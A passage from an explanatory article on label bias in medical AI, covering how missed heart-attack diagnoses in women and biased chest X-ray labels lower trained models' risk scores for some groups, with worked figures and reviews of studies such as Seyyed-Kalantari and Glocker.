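|---|---|---|
| Older test, 50 for everyone | 55 | 117 |
| Newer test, 26 for everyone | 80 | 142 |
| Newer test, 16 for women and 34 for men | 111 | 131 |

If the last row is correct, the older test missed 56 of 111 women (50%) and 14 of 131 men (11%). These percentages are the miss rates ρ, and the women's is almost five times the men's. The newer test with a shared limit would still have missed 31 women (28%) and no men. It would also have diagnosed 11 men whose results were below the men's limit, so a shared limit causes label errors in both directions. Unusual symptoms do not explain the women's higher miss rate, because 82% of the women with a heart attack or unstable angina had chest pain, as did 86% of the men.

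The calculation is partly circular, because the sex-specific limits define which patients count as missed. Shah and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the test. Within a year, 25% of the women identified only by the newer test had died or had another heart attack, compared with 24% of women identified by both tests and 4% of women without a heart attack. The increased risk remained after adjustment for age, kidney function and diabetes. The women identified only by the newer test were clearly ill, but there were just 56 of them, so the 25% figure is rough, and a high death rate does not by itself prove that they had heart attacks.

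A much larger trial found a smaller but still substantial gap. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) studied 48,282 patients at ten Scottish hospitals. Every hospital ran both the older and the newer troponin test throughout the trial. Doctors saw only the older test's results until their hospital switched, and only the newer test's results afterward. Random allocation determined when each hospital switched. Physicians who did not know which phase a patient belonged to reviewed every patient whose troponin was above the limit for their sex.

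| Reviewed diagnosis | Women below the older test's limit | Men below the older test's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 heart attack | 401 of 2,010 (20%) | 114 of 3,018 (4%) |
| Type 2 heart attack (oxygen demand exceeds supply) | 195 of 700 (28%) | 45 of 560 (8%) |
| Heart muscle damage without a heart attack | 673 of 1,673 (40%) | 123 of 1,137 (11%) |

Among all patients with heart muscle damage, including some the reviewers could not classify, the older test missed 1,470 of 4,991 women (29%) and 301 of 5,369 men (6%). These rates happen to be close to the invented 30% and 5% in the illustrative population. But more than half of the newly identified women the reviewers could classify had damage without a heart attack. For a label that means "type 1 heart attack", the relevant miss rates are 20% for women and 4% for men.

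The new limits did not measurably improve women's outcomes. Before the switch, 18% of women with heart muscle damage had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 17% after it. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the result is compatible with anything from an 8% reduction in risk to a 33% increase. Part of the reason may be that women were treated less often than men. After the switch, 15% of these women and 34% of the men had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. A correct label helps a patient only if treatment follows and works, so the lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the new labels were wrong.

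Separate limits for women and men had less effect in a study that used a test for troponin T, another form of the protein. *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* reports that they changed the diagnosis of two women and one man among 2,734 patients with suspected heart attacks, 32% of whom were women. That study started from a high-sensitivity test with a shared limit. In Edinburgh, switching from the older test to the newer one with a shared limit was enough to identify 25 of the 56 missed women. The number of women a hospital's records miss therefore depends on both the test and the limit.

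In August 2026, leading cardiology organisations agreed on a new definition of a heart attack with sex-specific thresholds, as Good News For The UK's *New universal heart attack definition aims to improve care for women* (2026) reports. Lee and colleagues noted in 2019 that the previous definition already recommended such thresholds. Laboratories may not follow these recommendations, however. In 2015, Shah and colleagues wrote that only about a third of laboratories used the 99th percentile at all. The Canadian CODE-MI trial is testing a lower limit for women in 24,000 participants, and BiotechHunter's *Hs-cTn* lists its completion date as March 2025.

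If more hospitals adopt separate limits, recorded heart attacks in women will rise even if the disease does not become more common. A dataset that spans the change would contain two definitions of the same label.

### Family doctors compared with an expert panel

The troponin studies began with patients whose doctors already suspected a heart attack. Bösner, Haasenritter and colleagues (2011), in *Gender bias revisited*, studied an earlier step, when a patient with chest pain sees a family doctor. In 74 German practices, doctors recorded what they thought was wrong with every patient over 35 who had chest pain. Six months later, a panel of a cardiologist, a family doctor and a researcher reviewed each patient's course and decided what had caused the pain. This method, called a delayed reference standard, allows time for disease to become apparent and includes patients whom the doctor had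 thought healthy.

The panel found coronary heart disease in 88 of 678 women and 92 of 534 men. The family doctors had not suspected it in 29 of those women (33%) and 28 of those men (30%). A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 11 percentage points fewer missed cases among women to 16 points more. The study therefore shows no sign of a large gap, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

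Bösner and colleagues found clearer differences among patients who did not have the disease. Doctors ordered exercise tests for 7.3% of these men and 4.3% of these women. Among patients who did not need urgent admission, doctors sent 3.6% of the men and 1.2% of the women to hospital. The researchers concluded that men were overinvestigated rather than women underinvestigated. Among patients who did need urgent admission, doctors sent 48.6% of the men and 36.4% of the women. Women fared worse in this group, but it had only about 70 patients, so the difference could easily be chance.

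The study could have undercounted missed heart disease for two reasons. The panel saw the family doctor's first diagnosis, which may have made it more likely to agree. The study also included only patients with chest pain, so it excluded women who had heart disease without that symptom.

The effect of that exclusion depends on how often symptoms differ. *Sex disparities in STEMI pathophysiology* (Gopal, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 88.3% of younger women and 92.4% of younger men with a heart attack had chest pain. It adds that many differences in symptoms shrink after adjustment for age and other illnesses. In the Scottish trial, where patients were older and had any kind of heart muscle damage, 66% of women and 74% of men had chest pain.

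Differences of this size would produce only a small gap in ρ on their own. Suppose clinicians miss 10% of heart attacks with chest pain and 50% of those without, in both sexes. They would then miss 14.7% of women's heart attacks and 13.0% of men's with the meta-analysis's figures, or 23.6% and 20.4% with the Scottish figures. A gap like the one the older troponin test caused would also require clinicians to treat women and men with the same symptoms differently, as some of the experiments suggest they do.

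Researchers can describe symptoms only in patients whose heart attacks clinicians recognised. If clinicians often miss heart attacks without chest pain, and women have more of them, the published figures understate the difference between the sexes.

### Late diagnoses and missing diagnoses

Suppose an emergency department mistakes a woman's heart attack for indigestion, and a cardiologist corrects the diagnosis two days later. Her record then contains both diagnoses, and her label will be wrong if a developer uses the emergency department's first diagnosis instead of the correct discharge diagnosis. A late correction can also cause an error when a model predicts diagnoses within a fixed period, because a patient whose heart attack is recorded after the period ends is labeled "no disease". If nobody corrects the mistake, the label will be wrong however the developer defines it.

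Most of the evidence on delay concerns errors that somebody eventually corrected. The registry comparison by sex is a reason for developers to avoid using first diagnoses as labels, but it gives little reason to think that final diagnoses are less accurate for women than for men. The troponin studies probably describe more lasting errors. Of the 56 women in Edinburgh whom only the newer test identified, doctors referred 11 to a cardiologist and sent one for angiography. Few of the others are likely to have received the diagnosis later in the same admission.

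Checking recorded diagnoses cannot reveal missing ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, treatment and prognosis of myocardial infarction* describes a review of records from a Chinese cohort of 512,000 adults, which confirmed 98% of the reported heart attacks it checked. This supports treating a recorded heart attack as reliable, but it cannot be used to estimate ρ, because the reviewers did not look for heart attacks among people without a report of heart disease.

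The Scottish and German studies did check patients whom clinicians had considered healthy, but their results were very different. In the Scottish study, an older blood test missed 20% of type 1 heart attacks in women and 4% in men. In the German study, family doctors' first impressions of chest pain missed 33% of cases in women and 30% in men. Neither study covers women who never sought care or whose doctors never suspected a heart problem, and neither supports a single miss rate for "heart disease in women" that a developer could apply to any dataset.

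For heart attacks, a developer can at least find out which troponin test a hospital used, with what limits and in which years. If the records contain concentrations from a high-sensitivity test, the developer can identify women whose results fell between the female limit and the shared one, and whose "no heart attack" labels are therefore worth rechecking. The older test could not measure such low concentrations reliably, so its results cannot be used this way.

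## How training turns missed labels into missed patients

A model trained on records with missed diagnoses learns to predict recorded disease, which is rarer than actual disease. How much this lowers a patient's score depends on the miss rate ρ, on whether clinicians miss cases at random, and on whether the model's inputs indicate the patient's group.

### Why the scores come out too low

Take all the women who share some set of features x, such as the same age, symptoms and test results. Their true risk, r(x), is the share of them who have the disease. Training pushes the model's output for these women towards the share whose label is "disease", because that is where the usual losses are smallest. If the records never list a healthy woman as sick, a model with enough data and flexibility therefore learns

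P(label is "disease" | x) = P(disease present | x) × P(label is "disease" | disease present, x).

The first factor on the right is r(x). If clinicians miss a random share ρ of women's cases, the second factor is 1 − ρ whatever the features are, so

learned risk = (1 − ρ) × r(x).

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved this while working on an incomplete database of proteins, and the algebra is the same for patients. They also tested it on computer-generated data in which only 20% of the positive examples had a positive label. In theory, clear positives should then score 0.20 instead of 1, and the labelled positives in their validation data scored 0.193 on average.

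In the illustrative population, ρ is 30% for women and 5% for men. Suppose a hospital flags every patient with a predicted risk of at least 10%. A woman is flagged only if her true risk is at least 0.10 / 0.70 = 14.3%, and a man only if his is at least 0.10 / 0.95 = 10.5%. For any cut-off t, the true risk needed is t / (1 − ρ). A well-fitted model also never gives a woman a score above 70%, however obvious her disease.

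The number of patients this harms depends on how many have a true risk between the intended cut-off and the effective one. In the earlier example with only two risk scores, 40% and 2.5%, the scaling would harm no one. A woman with a true risk of 40% would score 28%, and the hospital would still flag her.

Risks are usually more spread out. Suppose that true risk averages 10% in both groups, with most patients at low risk and a few at high risk (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9). With correct labels, the 10% rule would flag 736 of every 1,000 sick patients in either group. With the recorded labels, it flags 716 of 1,000 sick men and only 571 of 1,000 sick women. It also flags 21% of healthy women, compared with 35% under correct labels. The hospital is in effect applying a stricter cut-off to women, even though the model has not become worse at recognising disease in them.

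False diagnoses in the records push scores the other way. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the formula for errors in both directions. If φ is the share of healthy patients whom the records list as sick, then

learned risk = (1 − ρ) × r(x) + φ × (1 − r(x)).

If the records listed 1% of healthy women as sick, a woman would need a true risk of 13.0% to reach the 10% cut-off, instead of 14.3%. The false diagnoses would offset part of the harm from the missed ones, but the lower threshold would have no medical justification.

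### Ranking within a group and between groups

Multiplying every woman's risk by 0.7 leaves the women in the same order. Two women with true risks of 20% and 12% score 14% and 8.4%, so the one at higher risk still ranks first. AUROC depends only on this order, so the model that best ranks women by recorded disease also best ranks them by true disease.

Real models fall somewhat short of the best possible ranking, but random misses do not increase the shortfall much. Menon and colleagues derive an upper limit on the increase. For women in the illustrative population, a model whose AUROC is 0.010 below the best possible on the recorded labels is at most 0.0103 below the best possible on true disease status. Missed labels can still harm ranking when data are scarce, as in the undertesting simulation described earlier.

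The scores can rank women and men in the wrong order. A woman with a true risk of 13% scores 9.1%, while a man with a true risk of 10% scores 9.5%. For a woman to outrank a man, her true risk has to be at least 36% higher than his (0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36). This matters when a hospital gives a fixed number of places, such as scan appointments, to the patients with the highest scores.

A model can therefore have equal AUROCs in two groups but very different error rates at a shared cut-off. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern in real chest X-rays. They tested 117 models at each of two hospitals, and none had a significant race difference in AUROC. At the shared cut-off, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital (median gap 12 percentage points) and 54 at the other (median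 gap 6 percentage points).

The pattern held in 299 more models, including some that processed the images using a network with random, untrained weights. This suggests that the cause lies more in the patients, images or labels than in any particular network. Label bias is only one possible cause, which Lotfinia and colleagues did not test. A group's scores can also be lower because the finding really is less common in that group.

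### When misses depend on symptoms

The derivation so far assumes that clinicians miss cases at random within each group. Under instance-dependent noise, ρ varies with the patient's features, and the learned risk becomes (1 − ρ(x)) × r(x). Risks then shrink by different factors for different women, which can change how the women rank by risk.

Suppose, as in the earlier chest-pain example, that clinicians miss 10% of heart attacks with chest pain and 50% of those without it. A woman with chest pain and a true risk of 12% scores 10.8%, while a woman without chest pain and a true risk of 18% scores 9%. The 10% rule flags the first woman but not the second, whose risk is higher. This misranking also lowers AUROC among women, and no single correction factor for all women can fix it.

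Some kinds of instance-dependent noise preserve the ranking. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show that this happens if the miss rate depends only on true risk and falls as risk rises. True risk and the chance that a case is labelled then rise together, so their product, the learned risk, rises too. The condition is plausible for diseases that are harder to diagnose when patients have fewer symptoms. Chang and colleagues used a related condition from Menon and colleagues to analyse undertesting.

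Even then, the scores are too low, and the proportional shortfall is largest for patients at lower risk. If clinicians miss half the cases among patients with a true risk of 15% and a tenth of the cases among patients with a true risk of 60%, the model learns risks of 7.5% and 54%. It still ranks the two groups correctly, but the 10% rule no longer flags the lower-risk group.

The condition fails if something other than true risk affects who gets a diagnosis. Bekker and Davis note that whether a sick patient visits a doctor depends on how severe the symptoms are and on the patient's socioeconomic status. Severe symptoms usually go with higher risk, so the effect of severity can leave the ranking unchanged, but socioeconomic status can change it because two equally sick patients may have different chances of a diagnosis. If the inputs reveal which one is poorer, the model will learn a lower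 score for that patient.

A miss rate that rises with risk can also make a model rank patients in the wrong order. In one of Menon and colleagues' counterexamples, clinicians would miss 37% of cases among patients with a true risk of 42%, and 50% among those with a true risk of 50%. The model would learn risks of 27% and 25%, so it would rank the higher-risk patients lower.

### When the model cannot tell the groups apart

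A model can apply separate scaling factors to women and men only if its inputs reveal the patient's sex. Leaving out the patient's recorded sex may not prevent this, since a chest X-ray also reveals it. Subgroup separability measures how well a model can identify a patient's group from its input. Researchers usually estimate it by training a second model to predict the group and calculating that model's AUROC.

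*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* expresses the effect of separability as a weighted average. With the miss rates included, the formula is

learned risk(x) = Σ P(g | x) × (1 − ρ(g)) × r(x, g),

where the sum runs over the groups g, r(x, g) is the true risk of patients in group g with features x, and P(g | x) is the share of patients with those features who belong to the group. If the features identify the group with certainty, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If they say nothing about the group, the weights are simply the groups' shares of the data.

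Suppose that in the illustrative population, women and men with the same features have the same true risk, and the features carry no information about sex. Half of the patients at every x are then women, so the average miss rate is 17.5% and the model learns a risk of 0.825 × r(x). Every patient therefore needs a true risk of 0.10 / 0.825 = 12.1% to be flagged. With the spread of risks used above, the hospital flags 654 of every 1,000 sick patients in each group, compared with 736 under correct labels. An audit comparing women with men would find no gap, although the model underdiagnoses both.

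Most real inputs lie between these extremes. The table shows how high a patient's true risk must be for a flag, depending on the share of women among patients with the same features.

| Share of women among patients with these features | Average miss rate | True risk needed for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| 90% | 27.5% | 13.8% |
| 100% | 30% | 14.3% |

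A man whose features are much more common in women therefore gets a score nearly as low as a woman's. The same table shows the effect of group size when the features don't reveal sex. Everyone would need a true risk of 10.8% if women made up 10% of patients, and 13.8% if they made up 90%.

When the groups differ in true risk at the same x, the average miss rate weights each group by its share of the sick patients. A group with a higher disease rate therefore affects everyone's scores out of proportion to its size.

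Training is working as intended when the model uses sex in this way. If clinicians have missed more cases in women than in men, being a woman lowers the chance of a positive label, so a model that ignored sex would fit the records less well.

### Tests with injected errors

Researchers have tested this account by injecting errors into labels that they treat as correct.

In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) used five public datasets of skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They grouped the patients by sex, age, race or skin type, which gave eleven dataset-attribute pairs. For each pair, they trained models to predict the patient's group. The average AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.986 across the pairs.

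They then relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive training images as negative. For each pair, they trained ten disease models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and compared the models' accuracy on test images with unaltered labels.

None of the five pairs with separability below 0.9 had a significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy fell more in the mislabelled group as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, when divided by sex. Accuracy there also fell significantly for men, whose labels had not been changed. Jones and colleagues think the model learned separate rules for women and men, and so had fewer images to learn each rule from.

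Their theory predicts some harm to everyone when the groups are inseparable, but the experiment found no significant harm. They attribute this to the small share of labels that were altered, and the weighted average supports their explanation. In the HAM10000 skin dataset, women contribute about 37% of the positive images, so relabelling a quarter of those as negative lowers everyone's learned risk by about 9%. The models call an image positive when its score exceeds 50%, so an image would now need a true risk of about 55% to be called positive. Few images may lie between 50% and 55%. If the model could fully identify the affected group, that group's images would need a true risk of 67%.

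However, the chest X-ray datasets differ from the others in both separability and disease prevalence. Disease is far more common in them, so relabelling 25% of the positives changes a much larger share of all labels. The last column of the table shows 25% multiplied by the mislabelled group's disease prevalence.

| Dataset and mislabelled group | Separability (AUROC) | Share of the group's labels changed |
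|---|---|---|
| PAPILA retinal photographs, women | 0.642 | 5% |
| HAM10000 skin photographs, women | 0.723 | 3% |
| HAM10000 skin photographs, age 60 and over | 0.803 | 7% |
| PAPILA retinal photographs, age 60 and over | 0.812 | 8% |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin photographs, darker skin | 0.891 | 3% |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, age 60 and over | 0.920 | 24% |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, age 60 and over | 0.930 | 19% |
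| CheXpert chest X-rays, non-White patients | 0.936 | 23% |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, non-White patients | 0.951 | 16% |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, women | 0.980 | 23% |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, women | 0.986 | 17% |

Every pair with separability above 0.9 is a chest X-ray pair with at least 16% of the group's labels changed, and every pair below 0.9 has at most 8% changed, so accuracy might have fallen more in the chest X-rays even if separability had no effect. A loss is also harder to detect in the smaller datasets. PAPILA has only 420 images, and the models trained on its altered labels appeared to improve, though not significantly.

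To test the mechanism more directly, Jones and colleagues also froze each disease model and retrained only its final layer to predict the patient's group. For models trained on altered labels, the retrained layer predicted the group better where the group was easier to identify from the images themselves. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant association of this kind. The altered labels therefore seem to have led the models to use group information that they would otherwise have ignored.

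### Group size and the choice of cut-off

The mammography experiment in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* varied separability within one dataset, so differences in disease prevalence between datasets cannot explain its results. The models classified breast tissue as dense or not dense, with equal numbers of images in each class. Radiologists grade breast density, which is not a disease, on a scale from A to D, and the grades on either side of the line between dense and not dense are easy to confuse.

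The researchers injected errors by changing the label from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of the grade C patients in one group. They did not change any labels for grade D, the densest tissue. Some groups consisted of all images from one manufacturer's scanners, which a model could identify perfectly (AUROC 1.00). For comparison, they split the images at random into three equal groups, which a model could not tell apart (AUROC 0.50).

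They set the cut-off at whatever risk led the model to flag 10% of the non-dense images in a validation set, a separate sample that developers use to tune a model. In one version the validation labels were correct, and in the other they had the same errors as the training labels. The table shows sensitivity in the mislabelled group, measured against the original labels.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No errors | Errors in training only | Errors in training and validation |
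|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic scanners | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

With errors in one random third, sensitivity fell to about 83% in all three thirds when the validation labels were also wrong, so no gap appeared between them. When the errors were in the small Fujifilm or GE group, most of the harm stayed in that group. Its scores fell, but the cut-off hardly moved because nearly all the validation images came from Hologic scanners. The false positive rate for Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, as expected when scores drop and the cut-off stays fixed.

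Label errors in the large Hologic group did little damage as long as the validation labels were correct. The Hologic scores fell, but the cut-off fell with them, because the researchers chose it to keep the false positive rate at 10%. A hospital that flagged everyone above a fixed predicted risk would not get this protection.

When the validation labels were wrong too, sensitivity dropped to 51.8% for Hologic images, 84.4% for Fujifilm and 82.8% for GE. By the dataset's totals, relabelling 30% of Hologic's grade C images moves about 23,000 dense images into the "not dense" class, where they make up about a fifth of the total. A good model gives most of them high scores, and each one above the cut-off counts as a false positive. At the original cut-off, the measured false positive rate would be about 26% instead of 10%. Bringing it back down to 10% required a cut-off so high that the model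 missed almost half of the dense Hologic images.

Developers who take their training labels from hospital records usually take their validation labels from the same records, so the last column is probably the most realistic. The study has no separable group that makes up close to half of the data, as women would in many datasets. It also assumes that the original density labels were correct.

### Wrong labels can make groups more separable

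In their experiments, Jones and colleagues treat separability as a property of the images. A follow-up, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026), suggests that label bias also changes how strongly a model separates the groups internally. The researchers studied segmentation, in which a model outlines a region of an image instead of giving the whole image one label. In 30,000 photographs of faces, they shrank the outlines for a growing share of the women and left the men's unchanged.

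As that share rose from 0% to 100%, a measure of the distance between women's and men's images in the model's internal features rose from 0.10 to 0.29. The images were the same throughout, so the increase must have come from the labels or from chance variation in training. The injected errors made the labels depend on sex, so distinguishing women from men helped the model predict them.

The harm to women rose sharply once more than half of their outlines were wrong. Parikh and colleagues measured how well the model's outlines overlapped with the correct ones. The gap between men and women was 5.5 percentage points when half of the women's outlines were wrong, 17.0 when three-quarters were wrong and 21.0 when all were. The scaling formula may explain the jump after 50%. The true probability that a pixel near the edge of the region belongs inside it is close to 1. If half of the outlines wrongly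 exclude the pixel, the learned probability is close to 0.5, the usual cut-off. If more than half exclude it, the model leaves it out.

The face experiment is far from a clinical setting, but label bias can also widen gaps in medical segmentation. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that training on biased labels widened the fairness gap by 66%, from 0.040 to 0.066. It warns that the semi-automatic annotations many medical datasets rely on could have a similar bias.

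## The dispute over underdiagnosis by chest X-ray models

In the experiments with injected errors, researchers chose which labels would be wrong. With chest X-rays, they can study the errors that hospitals actually make, because large public collections record patients' age and sex and sometimes their race. Models trained on these collections miss disease more often in some groups than in others, but researchers disagree about how much of the difference comes from biased labels.

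### The 2021 study

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and four colleagues, used three public collections of chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH (112,120). The researchers also pooled all three into a fourth dataset of 707,626 images. They trained the same type of neural network five times on each dataset and averaged the results. The networks received only the images, not the patient's recorded age, sex or race.

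The labels came from software that searched radiologists' reports for a list of diseases. An image counted as "no finding" if the software marked none of these diseases as present. The researchers treated uncertain mentions as negative, so an image whose report mentioned only a possible pneumonia would also count as "no finding".

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues then compared how well the models predicted "no finding" in each group. Since "no finding" is the positive result, the false positive rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labels clear, which they call the underdiagnosis rate. The false negative rate, or overdiagnosis rate, is the share of patients without a recorded disease whom the model flags as having one.

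In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The comparisons by race and insurance come from MIMIC-CXR alone, which records these details only for patients admitted to intensive care.

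CheXpert and the pooled data also showed higher underdiagnosis rates for women and younger patients. The pattern reversed in the NIH data, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, different software produced the labels, and "no finding" covered a different list of diseases. The NIH centre also admits only patients with illnesses that its doctors are studying. The reversal suggests that the gaps depend on the patients and labels in a dataset, not just on how such networks read the images of women or young people.

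In most cases, groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. The researchers argued that noise alone could not explain this pattern. If a model were simply less reliable for Black patients, it would miss more of those who were sick and also flag more of those who were healthy. It would flag fewer healthy Black patients if it leaned towards calling Black patients healthy, though it would still miss more of the sick.

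The researchers also described the result as bias amplification, meaning that the models miss patients whom clinicians had diagnosed, in addition to those whom clinicians had missed. Every patient counted as missed by the models had been diagnosed by a clinician, because the underdiagnosis rate includes only patients whose reports mention a disease. But to show that the models make clinicians' bias worse, the researchers would have needed to know how often clinicians missed disease in each group. They did not have these figures, and they acknowledged that their labels might already contain the bias they were measuring.

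### Population, prevalence and annotation shift

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that this experiment cannot distinguish a biased model from a biased dataset. They describe three ways groups can differ. Under population shift, the groups differ in make-up, such as their mix of ages. Under prevalence shift, disease is more common in one group. Under annotation shift, annotators label similar shadows as disease in one group and as "no finding" in another. Label bias from missed diagnoses is a form of annotation shift.

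Population and prevalence clearly do differ in these data. Bernhardt and colleagues give the share of women in CheXpert with the label "no finding":

| Women in CheXpert | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

They argue that one cut-off for everyone will then produce unequal error rates even if an image indicates the same chance of disease in every group. Suppose, using invented figures, that images come in three kinds, with a 5%, 40% or 90% chance of disease whatever the patient's age. The model estimates these chances exactly, every label is correct, and the model classifies an image as clear if its chance of disease is below 50%.

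| | 1,000 older patients | 1,000 younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a 5% chance of disease | 300 | 600 |
| Images with a 40% chance | 200 | 200 |
| Images with a 90% chance | 500 | 200 |
| Sick patients called clear | 95 of 545 (17%) | 110 of 290 (38%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50 of 455 (11%) | 20 of 710 (3%) |

In the example, the underdiagnosis rate is more than twice as high for younger patients as for older ones, and the overdiagnosis rate is lower. Because the two rates differ in opposite directions, random noise is ruled out, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued, but the pattern is not evidence of biased labels. They also found that among patients their models called clear, a smaller share of the women and the young were sick. The same is true in the example, where 14% of the younger patients called clear were sick (110 of 800), compared with 19% of the older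 ones (95 of 500).

The 2021 paper had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when prevalence differs, because patients whom the model misses are worse off whatever the reason. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the consequences could be equally harmful, but reply that the remedy depends on the cause. Developers can deal with population and prevalence shift by resampling or reweighting the data, or by adjusting cut-offs, but with annotation shift they may have to label the images again.

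A further objection is that the test images had the same kinds of label error as the training images, because the researchers split each dataset at random. If radiologists overlook disease more often in Black patients, a model that has learned to repeat their omissions will agree with the test labels, and its unfairness may not show. A fair model that detects the overlooked disease will disagree with the labels and may look biased.

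The first half of that objection is strong, and it means the true gaps could be larger than the measured ones. The second half doesn't fit the gaps in dispute. When a fair model flags a sick patient who was wrongly labeled "no finding", the flag counts as overdiagnosis. Such a model would seem to overdiagnose Black patients, but the 2021 models seemed to underdiagnose them.

Bernhardt and colleagues also argue that the measured gaps can be treated as real only if the test labels are largely correct in every group. The training labels come from the same source, so they would then be largely correct too, and the models could not have learned a bias from them. This counts against the claim that the models inherited underdiagnosis from their labels, but it doesn't exclude other causes, such as having too few images of a group.

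Finally, the critics doubted the overall quality of the labels. On a sample that radiologists had annotated, the CheXpert software had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding". The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the software's "no finding" labels that are correct and the share of truly clear cases that it recognises. If the two shares were equal, about a quarter of the "no finding" labels would be wrong. Errors on that scale make comparisons between small groups especially unreliable.

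In a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) objected that the comparisons were open to confounding. A confounder is something that differs between the groups and also affects the error rate. Age is an obvious candidate, since the youngest patients had the highest underdiagnosis rates in most of the data. If Black patients in a dataset are younger than White patients, some of the difference in their underdiagnosis rates may be due to age.

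The original researchers answered both letters in one reply. *Diagnosis*, a news item in the magazine The Pathologist (Lee, 2022), reports that they agreed with several points about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to produce the "no finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases and that developers must address these before using such models in clinics. This is a more modest claim than that the models amplify bias, and the critics had never claimed that the models were fair.

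### Resampled test sets

The three critics and a colleague tested their explanation on two of the same collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021; journal version 2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues trained the same type of network on both. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average 56 years old and White patients 64. In MIMIC-CXR, the averages were 61 and 66, and 60% of the images of Black patients were of women, compared with 43% of the images of White patients.

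Without changing the trained models, the researchers resampled the test sets with replacement so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. They then compared error rates on the original and resampled test sets, using a cut-off that gave an overall false positive rate of 20%.

| Measure and test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis rate ("no finding"), CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
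| The same, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Underdiagnosis rate ("no finding"), MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| The same, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, CheXpert, original | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| The same, resampled | 78% | 80% | 72% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR, original | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| The same, resampled | 85% | 82% | 80% |

For "no finding", resampling removed the gap between Black and White patients in CheXpert and most of it in MIMIC-CXR. Changing the proportion of sick patients cannot by itself change an error rate calculated only among sick patients, so matching by age probably caused most of the reduction. This is good evidence that the racial gap in the 2021 study came largely from differences between the patients.

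Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's patients. The gaps hardly changed, which again suggests that they depend more on the test patients than on what a particular model learned. This evidence is weaker than the resampling, because the same software labelled both collections and radiologists at both hospitals could tend to miss the same findings.

The gap in underdiagnosis between women and men was small from the start. The underdiagnosis rate was 20% for both sexes in CheXpert, and 21% for women and 19% for men in MIMIC-CXR. Women are therefore among the groups named in 2021 for which the evidence of higher underdiagnosis is weaker.

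Resampling can explain a gap without removing it for the patients a hospital actually treats. With this cut-off, the Boston model would still classify 25% of sick Black patients as clear, compared with 19% of sick White patients.

For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, sensitivity was still five or six percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients after resampling. The models also flagged a smaller share of the Black patients who had no effusion, so they were giving Black patients lower scores in general. In the CheXpert training data, 33% of Black patients' images and 41% of White patients' images had the effusion label. In MIMIC-CXR, the figures were 16% and 27%. A model that can tell patients' race from the image could have learned this difference and lowered its scores for Black patients.

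Effusions may really be less common in the Black patients at these hospitals, in which case the labels may be sound. But radiologists may instead overlook more effusions in Black patients, which would make the recorded difference partly false. The fluid may also look different between groups, which *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) calls a presentation disparity. The paper gives the example of a group that doctors diagnose later, when the disease looks more severe. Resampling cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Glocker and colleagues note that it cannot correct wrong labels.

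### Checking the labels

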